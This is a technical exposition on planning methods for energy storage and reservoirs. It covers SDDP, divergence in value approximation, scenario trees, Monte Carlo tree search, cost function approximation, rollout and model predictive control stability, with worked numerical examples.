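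Until recently, the known upper limits on the number of passes the method needs with randomly drawn inflows grew exponentially with the number of periods $T$. *SDDP has polynomial iteration complexity in the horizon* (Leclère, 2026) proves that the expected number of passes whose policy misses the optimum by more than $\varepsilon$ per period grows at most like $T\,\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state. This assumes that the slopes of the cuts stay bounded however long the horizon is. Lengthening the horizon therefore raises the limit fairly slowly, while adding reservoirs can raise it steeply. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the limit by 4 for one reservoir and by 2,048 for ten.

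### A good fit and a bad decision

As in the selling problem, an error in the estimates matters only when it changes a decision. Adding 1,000 to every value changes no decision. But suppose a unit of storage is worth 40 and the price is 38, so the owner should buy. If the estimate is 3 too high at the present charge and 3 too low at the next, the unit seems to be worth 34 and the owner doesn't buy. Least-squares fitting nevertheless penalises the error of 1,000 far more heavily than the errors of 3.

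Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, give the general condition under which a learner picks a wrong decision. It does so when it overestimates that decision's value, relative to the best one's, by more than the difference between their true values. Errors that average out to zero can still cause this when the *action gap*, the difference in true value between the best and second-best decisions, is small. The wrong decision also changes which data the learner collects next.

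One remedy is to estimate slopes directly, as in the battery example, because decisions depend on them. Another is to average several separately trained estimates, which reduces the noise. Chen and colleagues use a version of this with networks that each estimate the whole distribution of future reward. The most direct remedy is to keep the formula but tune its weights in a simulator, as in a cost function approximation. On storage problems, tuning the weights worked better than fitting the same features to values, but it becomes impractical with many weights.

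### States that the simulation rarely reaches

Suppose that the battery starts empty and every estimate starts at 0. The program then treats stored energy as worthless, so it never buys any, never reaches a charged state, and never learns that a charged battery is valuable. Every estimate stays at 0, no matter how many simulations the program runs.

The simplest fix is to start with estimates that are too high. The program then tries the overvalued states and lowers their values based on the results. SDDP does this automatically because its cuts never exceed the true cost, so it tends to underestimate the cost of untested storage levels. Other fixes are to make some decisions at random or to start simulations from random states.

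Estimating values only from the states that a good policy visits can produce a worse policy than sampling states evenly. Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small problem whose optimal policy they could compute, using a quadratic formula for the values. When they sampled states evenly, the resulting policies earned 90–95% of the optimum. When they sampled the states that the optimal policy visits, the policies earned only 40–70%. The formula became very accurate at some charge levels and very poor at others, and the policy often swung back and forth between updates. They described this as a preliminary observation, but it makes sense, because to reject a bad option, the owner needs a reasonable value for the state it leads to, even though a good policy never goes there.

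### Values that grow without limit

Data from random decisions, or from another owner's records, come from a different policy than the one being valued. Reinforcement learning researchers call learning from such data *off-policy*. It becomes dangerous when combined with *function approximation*, in which a single formula or network covers many states, and *bootstrapping*, in which one estimate helps to correct another, as the 0 for an empty battery did. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the *deadly triad*.

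*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows the danger with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero and the discount factor is 0.99, so both states are worth 0. A learner estimates their values as $\theta$ and $2\theta$, where $\theta$ is a single adjustable weight, so $\theta=0$ gives the correct values. If $\theta$ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, an update at state 1 moves its value from 1 towards $0.99\cdot2=1.98$, which raises $\theta$ to 1.098. An update at state 2 moves its value from $2\theta$ towards $1.98\theta$, which lowers $\theta$ by only 0.4%.

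A learner that follows the process visits state 1 once and state 2 from then on, so the small reductions bring $\theta$ to 0. If the learner instead updates both states equally often, $\theta$ grows by about 9% a round and reaches about 7,700 after a hundred rounds. The estimates would also settle at 0 if the learner kept a separate table entry for each state, or if it used observed rewards instead of the estimated value of the next state.

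*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes any two of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning as safe together. Its example is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program, which combined bootstrapping with function approximation but learned from its own play. This is a good rule of thumb, not a theorem. The convergence guarantee covers linear formulas that estimate the value of a fixed policy, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which training diverged on data from the learner's own policy.

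Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to play video games, has all three ingredients. Two techniques made it work. *Experience replay* trains the network on random samples of stored experience, and a *target network*, an older copy that stays frozen for a while, supplies the values used for bootstrapping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the success to stability that was good enough in practice, but holds that the underlying danger remains. In the two-state example, $\theta$ still grows by about 19% at each refresh, even if the learner freezes a copy of $\theta$ and fits both states to it perfectly before refreshing the copy.

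A more thorough remedy changes the update itself. In 1995 Leemon Baird, who had built an early example of divergence, proposed adjusting the weights to reduce the difference between each state's value and the value implied by the next state. In the two-state example, that difference is smallest at $\theta=0$, so the method finds the correct answer. When transitions are random, it can settle on a different answer from the usual one. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that related *gradient temporal-difference* methods converge even with off-policy data and neural networks, though its authors know of no proof that these methods reach the best possible estimate.

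Even estimates that stay finite can be systematically too high. Suppose two decisions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is then 0.5 on average, and Q-learning passes this excess back to earlier states. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reduces the excess by using one value function to pick the best next decision and a separate one to value it, so a decision picked because the first function overestimates it is less likely to be overestimated by the second.

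Chen and colleagues found another source of inflation. When a network learns that a decision led to a reward in one state, it tends to raise the value of the same decision in the next, similar state, which in turn raises the value in the first. If this continued, a single reward of 1 with a discount factor of 0.99 could inflate the estimate to 100. They limit this feedback, combine several estimates, and watch for a few network weights growing far larger than the rest. With these measures, training was steadier and scores were competitive on two sets of video games, Atari-100K and Procgen.

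### Values that go out of date

A value estimate reflects the conditions it was fitted to. If a new solar farm halves midday prices, an owner who follows the battery's stored values will keep buying at night until they refit the values. A direct lookahead accounts for the change as soon as the price forecast includes it.

The owner can add the changing condition, such as tomorrow's forecast, to the state, but every addition makes the estimate harder to fit. Otherwise the owner can keep updating the estimate and give recent observations more weight. Powell describes a fitting method with a factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the weight of every old observation at each update. With $\lambda=0.99$, an observation keeps about 37% of its weight after a hundred updates. A smaller factor adapts faster but makes the estimates noisier, because they rely more heavily on fewer observations.

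Values can also be wrong from the start because the simulated conditions were unrealistic. Durante and colleagues warn that if simulated calm spells are shorter than real ones, the policy won't prepare for a wind farm that underperforms for hours on end. *Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) used SDDP to estimate the value of water in a reservoir in the Senegal River basin. The average was 79 dollars per megawatt-hour, within 3% of the figure from an independent program, but in 50 paired simulations the policy did no better than a deterministic counterpart. The inflow model had misjudged how dry the driest months get, with an error of more than 100% at the tenth percentile, and stored water matters most in those months.

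## Planning several steps ahead at the moment of decision

A decision maker who plans anew for each decision has no stored values to go out of date, but has to do the computing when the decision is due. In *Direct lookahead approximations (DLAs)*, Powell describes direct lookahead as "the policy you use when all else fails", and adds that the other policies usually do fail.

### The planning loop

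The battery owner who redoes the schedule every hour builds a lookahead model of the next $H$ hours from the current state and forecasts, solves it, carries out only the first decision, and discards the rest. When the next hour's information arrives, the owner starts again. Every plan covers $H$ hours, so its end moves forward with the clock, which is why planners call this a *receding* or *rolling horizon*.

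The discarded decisions still help determine the one that is carried out. The owner buys at two in the afternoon because the plan is to sell at seven in the evening, even if the owner does something different at seven.

### A plan for the battery as a linear program

Suppose the battery serves a building that can also draw power from a wind farm and from the grid. Number the hours of the plan from $k=0$, which is now, to $k=H$. In each hour the owner chooses five flows of energy: wind to the building ($w_k$), wind to the battery ($u_k$), grid to the building ($g_k$), grid to the battery ($c_k$) and battery to the building ($b_k$). Following Powell and Ghadimi, the owner minimises the total cost of grid power,

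$$\min\ \sum_{k=0}^{H} p_k\,(g_k+c_k)$$

subject to four conditions in every hour:

$$w_k+b_k+g_k=D_k$$
$$w_k+u_k\le E_k$$
$$R_{k+1}=R_k+u_k+c_k-b_k$$
$$0\le R_{k+1}\le R^{\max}$$

Here $p_k$ is the price, $D_k$ the building's demand, $E_k$ the available wind and $R_k$ the charge. The values for $k=0$ are known, and the later ones are forecasts. The conditions require that the building's demand is met, that wind use doesn't exceed the available wind, that the charge changes by what goes in and out, and that the charge stays between empty and full. The flows can't be negative, except for $c_k$, which is negative when the owner sells to the grid. The equation for the charge makes this a planning problem. Without it, the owner could solve each hour separately, and the myopic policy would be optimal.

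Every condition is linear, so standard software can solve the problem even when it is large. A 24-hour plan for one battery has only about 150 unknowns. Ghadimi and Powell (2022), in *Stochastic Search for a Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, add battery losses and limits on charging speed, and the problem stays linear.

A small example shows what such a plan can miss. It is five o'clock, the battery is empty, and the grid price is 40. There is no wind now, and the building needs no power until six, when it will need 10 units and the price will be 100. The forecast for six is 10 units of wind, but the true amount will be 6 or 14 with equal probability. The owner can't sell to the grid, so any surplus is wasted.

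An owner who treats the forecast as certain plans to meet all the demand with wind and buys no power. If only 6 units arrive, the owner replans at six o'clock, but the missing 4 units then cost 400. The average cost is 200. Buying 4 units at five o'clock would cost 160 and cover both cases. Replanning corrects the plan each hour, but the owner can no longer buy at the earlier, lower price.

### What each simplification loses

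Powell lists seven ways to make the lookahead model simpler than the base model. The first is the choice just described, between a single forecast and a model that includes uncertainty. A single forecast leaves out the value of insurance, such as the 4 extra units, and the value of keeping options open, which mattered in the selling problem.

One of three simplifications that apply to any plan is a shorter horizon. In the 2014 tutorial, Powell gives the example of a ten-year reservoir simulation, for which plans that look one year ahead may be good enough. A shorter plan ignores whatever happens after it ends. For example, when prices are positive, the best plan for a battery always ends with the battery empty unless the owner assigns a value to the leftover energy.

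Another way to simplify the lookahead calculation is to use coarser units of time, or to round states and decisions. If the price alternates between 20 and 80 every hour, a storage owner who plans in two-hour blocks sees an average price of 50 in every block and no reason to trade. An hourly plan would have the owner buy at 20 and sell at 80 all day.

The owner can also treat something that changes as fixed. Forecasts are the most common case, because almost every planner updates the forecast between plans but assumes within each plan that it will never change. Suppose the owner in the small case can also buy at half past five, at 45, and that the forecast will be exact by then. An owner who waits has an even chance of needing to buy 4 units for 180 or needing none, so the average cost is 90. Now suppose the owner's model includes both wind levels but assumes that nothing new will be known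 before six. In that model, buying later at 45 is worse than buying now at 40, so the owner buys at once and pays 160.

The remaining three simplifications arise only when the plan contains uncertainty. A planner may use a simple policy for the later decisions, because searching for the best decision at every future point would take too long. In the earlier battery example, the owner holds one unit at a price of 32, with a one-in-ten chance each hour of a jump to 210. If the plan has the owner sell in the next hour at any price, holding the unit is worth 30, so the owner sells now. If the plan has the owner wait for a jump and otherwise sell in the last hour, holding is worth 64.2, which is the exact value. A poor policy for later decisions makes the future look worse than it is, especially after decisions whose benefit depends on acting well later.

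Planners also replace all possible futures with a sample. A sample of ten prices for the next hour contains no jump to 210 about 35% of the time, and an owner with such a sample would plan as if jumps could not happen. Finally, planners who merge stages assume that all the uncertainty clears up right after the first decision, which led the seller to overestimate the value of waiting.

### Scenario trees

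To put uncertainty in the plan, the owner can write down several possible futures, called *scenarios*, with a probability for each. The owner then chooses one decision for now and a separate set of later decisions for each scenario:

$$\min_{x,\;x_k(\omega)}\ \Big(C(S_t,x)+\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)\sum_{k=1}^{H}C_k\big(x_k(\omega),\omega\big)\Big)$$

Here $\omega$ is a scenario, $p(\omega)$ is its probability, and $C$ is now a cost. This is the two-stage model. With 100 scenarios, it is about 100 times as large as the plan with one forecast, but it is still a linear program if the original plan was.

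The current decision $x$ does not depend on the scenario $\omega$, because the owner doesn't yet know which scenario will occur. Without this restriction, the owner in the small case would plan to buy 4 units at five o'clock in the low-wind scenario and none in the high-wind scenario. The average cost would be 80, but the owner could not follow this plan without knowing the scenario. With the restriction, the model correctly gives a purchase of 4 units at a cost of 160.

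In a multistage tree, the same restriction applies to every later decision. Two scenarios must share their decisions for as long as they look the same:

$$x_k(\omega)=x_k(\omega')\quad\text{whenever } \omega \text{ and } \omega' \text{ agree on everything revealed up to hour } k$$

Stochastic programmers call this *nonanticipativity*. It gives the model its tree shape, because scenarios share a branch until some piece of information separates them. Each branch point marks when the owner will learn something. In the small case, the best plan is to wait, at a cost of 90, if the tree splits at half past five, and to buy now if it splits at six.

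The restriction that scenarios must share decisions can be too tight or too loose. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets up two versions of a plan for a car-charging site with its own solar panels. In the first, all scenarios share one schedule for the entire horizon, so the operator cannot react to new information. In the second, they share only the first decision, as if the operator learned the whole future one step later. A real operator's ability to react is somewhere between the two.

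The trouble with a proper multistage tree is its size. With three possible outcomes every hour, a 24-hour tree has about 282 billion paths. Each additional uncertain quantity multiplies the number of branches at each point. The charging study uses three values each for charging demand, solar output and price, which gives 27 combinations even though its tree branches only once.

Planners therefore branch rarely. *Diffusion-Based Scenario Tree Generation for Multivariate Time Series Prediction* (2025) plans three days of trades for a battery in New York's day-ahead electricity market, using a scenario tree that branches once a day. The planner carries out the first stage of the plan and replans when new prices appear.

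A tree drawn in advance also has the same branches whatever the decision maker does, so it doesn't suit problems in which decisions affect what happens or what the decision maker learns. For example, a repair crew's choice of street determines which power lines it will see.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds the tree as it runs, mostly exploring the parts that look promising. It starts with only the current state and repeats four steps, which *Direct lookahead* (Powell, 2019) describes as follows.

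1. **Selection.** Starting from the present state, the program picks a decision, samples what happens next, and continues until it reaches a state that isn't in the tree yet.
2. **Expansion.** It adds that state to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there, it follows a simple fixed policy, the *rollout policy*, to the end of the horizon and records the total reward.
4. **Backpropagation.** It goes back up the path and updates the average value and the visit count of each decision along it.

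When time runs out, the program returns the decision at the top of the tree that looks best.

During selection, the program has to balance trying good decisions again against learning more about the others. It chooses

$$x=\arg\max_{x}\left(C(s,x)+\hat V(s,x)+\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}\right)$$

where $\hat V(s,x)$ is the average reward that has followed decision $x$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the program has tried $x$ there. The last term is a bonus for decisions that it has tried only a few times, and the constant $\kappa$ sets its size. Since the bonus is in the same units as the rewards, the right $\kappa$ differs from problem to problem.

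The seller in the earlier example has an offer of 60 and three more to come. Suppose the program has run eight simulations. It sold in six, getting 60 each time, and waited in two, getting 20 and 60. With $\kappa=50$, selling scores $60+29.4=89.4$ and waiting scores $40+51.0=91.0$. The program tries waiting next, although its average is lower, because two attempts give only a rough estimate of its value.

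The program samples the next offer, say 20. This situation is not yet in the tree, so the program adds it. The rollout policy accepts the first offer of 60 or more, or the last offer if none reaches 60. Here it refuses the 20, refuses another 20, and takes a final offer of 100. The average payoff from waiting rises from 40 to 60, and the bonus for waiting shrinks.

Over many simulations, this rollout policy would earn 72.5 on average after waiting, so the seller shouldn't take the 60. But the policy wrongly accepts 60 from the next buyer. As the program revisits that position, it finds that refusing brings 65 on average. The tree then overrides the rollout policy there, and the estimate for waiting moves towards the true 73.75. Because the bonus of a neglected decision keeps growing, the program continues to try every decision, and with unlimited time it finds the best one in the lookahead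 model.

The method can handle a huge number of possible states because it visits only a few of them. But it has to try each possible decision, so it works poorly when there are many. For example, it can't assign 2,000 cars to passengers unless the program considers only a sample of the assignments. The method also needs a fast rollout policy that is reasonably close to the best one. Game programs often replace the rollout with a learned value, which the next section covers.

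Powell's example is a truck repairing power lines after a storm such as Hurricane Sandy. The utility knows which customers have phoned to report an outage, but not which lines are down. The state therefore includes a probability of damage for every segment of line, which makes the number of possible states infinite. Tree search still suits the problem because the truck has only a few streets to choose from at each junction. What the crew sees also changes the probability of damage on other segments. In one of Powell's diagrams, that probability rises from 0.60 to 0.715 on two segments after the crew has dealt with three other suspect ones.

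Powell warns that updating so many probabilities inside the search may take too long. *The Information-Collecting Vehicle Routing Problem* (2023), which describes the storm problem in full, simplifies the lookahead model so that the only new information in it is whether a tree has fallen on a given segment.

### The dispute over uncertainty

Researchers in stochastic programming, the field that developed scenario trees, include uncertainty in the plan itself. Powell and Ghadimi argue that it is often better to keep the plan deterministic, add a few adjustable numbers, and tune them by trial in a realistic simulator. They point out that industry has long done something similar by instinct. Hospitals keep extra type O-negative blood because anyone can receive it, and drivers leave early in case of traffic. But people in industry rarely test how large the margin should be.

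For the battery, the adjustment is a factor $\theta_k$ on each wind forecast, so that the wind condition for later hours becomes

$$w_k+u_k\le\theta_k E_k$$

In the small case, a factor of 0.6 leads the owner to plan for 6 units of wind and buy 4 units at five o'clock. This is the right decision, and the plan is no harder to solve than before. If the owner can also buy at half past five with an exact forecast, a simulator that includes the update will show that a factor of 1 is better, since it leads the owner to wait. The simulator can include every forecast update with little extra computation. To include them, a stochastic plan would have to add the whole set of forecasts to the state, which means 24 more dimensions for a 24-hour forecast.

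Ghadimi and Powell tested the idea on a storage system with wind, a battery and the grid. Only the wind was uncertain. In each period, the simulator changed every forecast by a random amount, typically a fixed fraction of the forecast. These errors added up, so forecasts for distant periods were the least reliable. The plan covered the next 23 periods, and they estimated each policy's performance from 1,000 simulated runs.

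With perfect forecasts, the best factor was 1, as expected. With noisy forecasts, a different constant factor did better. At a noise level of 0.2, a single constant improved the result by about \$5,000 compared with the unadjusted plan, while a separate factor for each of the 23 periods improved it by at least \$40,000. A single factor applies the same adjustment to the next hour's forecast and to tomorrow's, though the next hour's is much more reliable.

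Finding 23 good factors takes some care, because no formula gives the simulated cost as a function of the factors. The program instead runs the simulator twice on the same random wind, once with the current factors $\theta$ and once with all of them shifted slightly in a random direction $v$. It then estimates the slope of the cost $F$ as

$$\frac{F(\theta+\eta v)-F(\theta)}{\eta}\,v$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the shift, and moves the factors against the average of many such estimates. The cost can have several local minima, so the search may end in different places depending on where it starts.

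In their companion paper, Powell and Ghadimi applied factors to both wind and demand, using wind forecasts from PJM, which runs a large part of the eastern US grid. Most starting points led to improvements of 20% to 50%.

These are large gains for a plan that takes no longer to solve. But the 2022 storage studies compare it only with the same plan without the factors. Their results support adjusting the forecast when a planner uses only one, but don't establish that the adjusted plan beats one that includes uncertainty.

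Mortimer and Mieth (2024), in *Managing Risk using Rolling Forecasts in Energy-Limited and Stochastic Energy Systems*, use a stochastic plan as the baseline for an adjusted one. Their system has wind, a battery and a hydrogen store that the operator can refill only every seventh day, and they model a year of daily decisions with Danish demand data. They tune the factor on the wind forecast so that one deterministic plan can replace a plan over a set of wind scenarios, which moves the heavy computing from the moment of decision to the tuning. They also tune it for cautious operators, to reduce either the average cost of the worst outcomes or the risk of a large power shortage. Their stochastic plan, however, has one battery and hydrogen schedule for all the scenarios and adapts only the use of wind. This leaves out most of the operator's ability to react, so an adjusted plan that matched it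 wouldn't be shown to match a full tree.

Unlike a stochastic plan, a fixed factor also doesn't adjust to the price. Suppose the price at five o'clock in the small case is 40 on half of all days and 60 on the others. At 60, insurance isn't worth buying, because a unit saves 100 only half of the time. With a factor of 0.6, the owner buys 4 units every day, for an average cost of $(160+240)/2=200$. A factor of 1 also costs 200 on average, and no other single factor does better. With a plan that includes both wind scenarios, the owner buys only when the price is 40, and the average cost falls to 180. The owner could let the factor depend on the price, but would first have to realise that the price matters, whereas the scenario plan takes it into account automatically.

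Weather is another reason to use scenario trees. Calm days tend to follow calm days, and a single forecast, however adjusted, can't represent both a calm week and a windy one. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) therefore uses a scenario tree for a power system whose storage has to last several days.

Some of Powell and Ghadimi's criticisms apply less to trees than to the usual way of building them. Most methods choose branches that match the statistics of the uncertain quantity, which can merge outcomes that call for different decisions. Suppose the seller's tree has room for only two branches at the next offer, so two of the three possible offers, 20, 60 and 100, have to share a branch and a decision. Replacing the two offers in a branch with their average gives a mean squared error of 200 for 60 and 100, and 267 for 20 and 60, so the statistics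 favor grouping 60 with 100. But the seller should refuse both 20 and 60, so grouping those two does not lower the value of waiting. Grouping 60 with 100 leads the seller to accept both, which lowers the value of waiting by 1.25.

Bruneel, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2026) generalize this in *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints*. They define the *regret* of a branch point as the average extra cost of making one shared decision there instead of the best decision for each history it covers, assuming that all later decisions use full information. They prove that the total loss from grouping is exactly the sum of these regrets, each weighted by the probability of reaching its branch point. In the seller's bad grouping, the regret is 2.5 and the probability is one half, which gives the loss of 1.25. The result holds when the uncertainty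 affects costs but not which decisions are possible, as with a battery facing uncertain prices.

Computing the exact regrets would require the solution to the original problem, so Bruneel and colleagues estimate them from values learned in advance. They then build each tree step by step to keep the estimated regret low. On storage and production-planning problems, these trees led to better decisions than trees of the same size built by sampling or by statistical distance, even when the learned values were too poor to produce good decisions on their own. *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach and trains a program to build trees, with the resulting cost of operation as its reward. Both methods evaluate the tree by the decisions it leads to, as Powell and Ghadimi do with the forecast.

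Solving a scenario tree can also be easier when the problem has a simple structure. *Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms* (2026) computes the cost of every possible charge level at once, as a piecewise linear function. Averaging over branches then only requires adding such functions, so the method solves a storage problem on the tree exactly, without cuts or a grid of charge levels. The tree must still be small enough to build.

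Bruneel and colleagues compared their trees with other trees, and Ghadimi and Powell compared their adjusted plans with an unadjusted one, so it is still unclear which improvement is worth more on the same battery.

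## Planning a few steps and then using a value estimate

A planner can plan a few steps with the latest forecast and then add a *terminal value*, the estimated value of the state in which the plan ends. This helps account for what happens after the plan's horizon, which a plan alone leaves out, and for changes since the value estimate was fitted, which the estimate alone doesn't reflect.

### The combined formula

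$$X^{H}_t(S_t)=\arg\max_{x}\Big(C(S_t,x)+\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{\pi}\ \tilde{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{k}\,C\big(\tilde S_{t,k},X^{\pi}(\tilde S_{t,k})\big)+\gamma^{H}\,\bar V_{t+H}(\tilde S_{t,H})\ \Big|\ \tilde S_{t,1}\Big]\ \Big|\ S_t,x\Big]\Big)$$

Here $H$ counts the decisions in the plan, including the current one. If $H=1$, the sum is empty, and the planner compares options by their immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which is indirect lookahead. If $\bar V$ is zero everywhere, only the planned rewards remain, which is direct lookahead.

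The small battery from the earlier example holds up to four units and can charge at most three an hour. Suppose that the estimated values of its successive units are 50, 40, 35 and 20 at every hour. The battery is empty, the price is 30, and the forecast for the next hour is 25. With a two-hour plan and no terminal value, the owner buys nothing, because the forecast price is too low to resell at a profit. With the estimate alone, the owner buys three units now for 90, and their estimated value is 125. With a two-hour plan that uses the estimate at its end, the owner waits an hour and buys the three units for 75.

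The terminal value need not make the plan harder to solve. The owner can split the final charge into four parts $r_1,\dots,r_4$, each between 0 and 1, and subtract $50r_1+40r_2+35r_3+20r_4$ from the cost. The plan is still a linear program, and the lowest-cost solution fills the parts in order because each part is worth less than the one before. A reservoir operator can add cuts to a plan in a similar way, using one extra variable that must be at least as large as every cut.

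Powell expects that combining planning with a value estimate will make a good estimate easier to find and give better results for the same horizon, so the planner can look fewer steps ahead. The seller's case shows why, since planning one step reduced an error of 15 in the estimate to 8.75.

### Rollout

A planner who already has a workable policy can get a terminal value without fitting a value function. Rollout simulates this *base policy* from the state each current option leads to, and the planner picks the option with the best average total. The base policy makes later decisions only in the simulation, and the planner repeats the procedure at each real decision.

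Suppose the seller's base policy is to take whatever offer comes next. Waiting is then worth 50, however many offers remain. Rollout compares each offer with 50, so it refuses 20 and accepts 60 or 100. This policy earns 72.5 on average from three future offers. If the seller uses it as the new base policy, the simulated values of waiting are 50, 65 and 72.5 with one, two and three offers to come. Rollout then refuses 60 unless at most one offer is still to come. This policy is optimal and earns 73.75 on average from three future offers.

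Repeating rollout in this way is *policy iteration*, a standard method for solving Bellman's equation. Every round is at least as good as the one before, provided that the simulated values are exact. To prove this, let $V^{\mu}(s)$ be what the base policy $\mu$ earns on average from state $s$, and let $\rho$ be the rollout policy. The base policy's own decision is one of the options that rollout compares, so rollout's choice must score at least as well:

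$$V^{\mu}(s)=C(s,\mu(s))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\mu}(s')\,|\,s,\mu(s)\big]\ \le\ C(s,\rho(s))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\mu}(s')\,|\,s,\rho(s)\big]$$

The right-hand side describes someone who follows rollout once and the base policy afterwards. But the same inequality holds at the next state $s'$, so we can replace $V^{\mu}(s')$ with the corresponding expression there, which can only raise the total. After $n$ replacements,

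$$V^{\mu}(s)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{k}C\big(s_k,\rho(s_k)\big)+\gamma^{n}V^{\mu}(s_n)\Big]$$

where the states $s_k$ are those that rollout visits, starting from $s_0=s$. In a problem with a last period, enough replacements leave only the rewards that rollout earns. Without a last period, the final term shrinks to zero if $\gamma<1$ and rewards are bounded. Either way, $V^{\mu}(s)\le V^{\rho}(s)$.

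Simulating to the end can take too long, so planners often use *truncated rollout*. They simulate the base policy for some number of steps and add a value estimate for the state it reaches. This takes less computation and makes the results less noisy, but the planner is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy. Suppose the seller's base policy is to hold out for 100 until the last offer. Waiting for the three offers under this policy earns 71.875 on average. If the seller simulates only the next offer and then values two remaining offers at 40, waiting seems to be worth $\tfrac14\cdot100+\tfrac34\cdot40=55$. The seller therefore takes the 60 and earns 11.875 less than the base policy would on average.

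The proof requires only that planning one step from $V^{\mu}$ gives at least as high a number. Any estimate with this property, even if it is not the value of an actual policy, is therefore a lower limit on what the one-step policy will earn.

### Terminal costs and stability

Control engineers usually minimise costs, and many of their problems have no last period, such as holding a machine at a target position indefinitely. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy stable if its total cost is finite from every starting state. With a short horizon and no terminal cost, a controller can find the optimal plan at every step and still be unstable.

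Suppose a machine's deviation from its target is $x$, and the controller applies a correction $u$. The next deviation is $2x+u$, so the deviation doubles without a correction. The penalty in each period is $x^2+u^2$.

With a one-step plan and no terminal cost, the controller chooses $u=0$, because a correction adds to the current cost and reduces only later costs. A two-step plan minimises $x^2+u^2+(2x+u)^2$, which gives $u=-x$ and a next deviation of exactly $x$. When the controller replans, it makes the same correction again, so it incurs a cost of $2x^2$ in every period. A three-step plan is the shortest that shrinks the deviation. It halves the deviation each period, at a total cost of $4.33x^2$, compared with $4.24x^2$ for the optimal policy.

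A terminal cost can replace the extra planning steps. If a one-step plan adds a cost of $K$ times the square of the final deviation, the controller chooses $u=-2Kx/(1+K)$, and the next deviation is $2x/(1+K)$. The deviation shrinks whenever $K$ is above 1. A one-step plan with $K=3$ makes the same corrections as the three-step plan without a terminal cost.

For more complicated systems, engineers look for a terminal cost $\tilde J$ that satisfies

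$$\tilde J(x)\ \ge\ \min_{u}\big\{g(x,u)+\tilde J(f(x,u))\big\}$$

where $g$ is the cost of one period and $f$ gives the next state. This is the rollout inequality with costs in place of rewards, and the same argument shows that the resulting policy costs at most $\tilde J(x)$. If $\tilde J$ is finite, the policy is stable. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary: for the machine it requires $K$ to be at least 4.24, although any $K$ above 1 gives a stable policy.

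The cost of any stable controller satisfies the condition. For example, the crude controller $u=-1.2x$ costs $6.78x^2$. Using that as the terminal cost of a one-step plan gives a stable policy that costs $4.32x^2$, within about 2% of the optimum.

Many systems also have limits that the state must never cross. A plan that ends just inside a limit may leave no way to stay inside it afterwards. One remedy Bertsekas describes is to work out in advance the set of states from which the controller can always stay within the limits. Another is to replace the limits with steep penalties.

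### One planned step as a Newton step

The crude controller's cost was 60% above the optimum, and planning one step ahead removed almost all of the excess. Bertsekas explains such gains by showing that one-step lookahead is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by following its tangent line.

A simpler system shows how this works. The next state is $x'=x+u$ and each period again costs $x^2+u^2$. The optimal total cost has the form $Kx^2$, and substituting this into Bellman's equation gives

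$$K=F(K),\qquad F(K)=\frac{K}{1+K}+1$$

The solution is $K^*=1.618$. If a one-step plan has the terminal cost $Kx^2$, the controller minimises $x^2+u^2+K(x+u)^2$ and so applies $u=Lx$ with $L=-K/(1+K)$. Bertsekas (2024), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the total cost of following such a rule for ever, which for this system is

$$K_L=\frac{1+L^2}{1-(1+L)^2}$$

With a terminal coefficient of 1, the controller applies $u=-x/2$, and the policy costs $1.667x^2$.

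To see the connection with Newton's method, suppose that the controller uses a fixed rule $u=Lx$ for one period and that the cost of all later periods is $Kx^2$. The total cost is then $F_L(K)x^2$, where $F_L(K)=(1+L)^2K+1+L^2$ is a straight line in $K$. The curve $F$ is the minimum of these lines at each $K$, so the line for the rule that the planner picks is tangent to the curve.

At $K=1$, the planner picks $L=-\tfrac12$, whose line $1.25+0.25K$ is tangent to $F$ at that point, where both equal 1.5. The true cost of using this rule forever is the solution of $K=1.25+0.25K$, which is 1.667. Newton's method, starting from 1, does the same calculation, because it replaces the curve with its tangent and solves the resulting linear equation.

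The table gives the cost of several policies for this system.

| Policy | Cost coefficient | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| One step, terminal coefficient 0 | infinite | infinite |
| One step, terminal coefficient 0.1 | 5.810 | 259% |
| One step, terminal coefficient 1 | 1.667 | 3.0% |
| One step, terminal coefficient 5 | 1.743 | 7.7% |
| Two steps, terminal coefficient 1 | 1.619 | 0.06% |
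| Rollout of the one-step policy from 1 | 1.6182 | 0.01% |
| Optimal policy | 1.6180 | 0 |

With a terminal coefficient of zero, the controller never moves the state, so the cost is infinite. Near the correct coefficient, the policy's excess cost shrinks roughly as the square of the coefficient's error. For example, the policy's cost is 0.049 too high when the coefficient is 0.618 too low, but only 0.001 too high when the coefficient is 0.118 too low.

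In a two-step plan, only the first step acts as a Newton step. The second step moves the terminal coefficient from 1 to $F(1)=1.5$, and the Newton step starts from that value. Rollout of the one-step policy is more accurate because it takes two Newton steps, from 1 to 1.667 and then to 1.6182.

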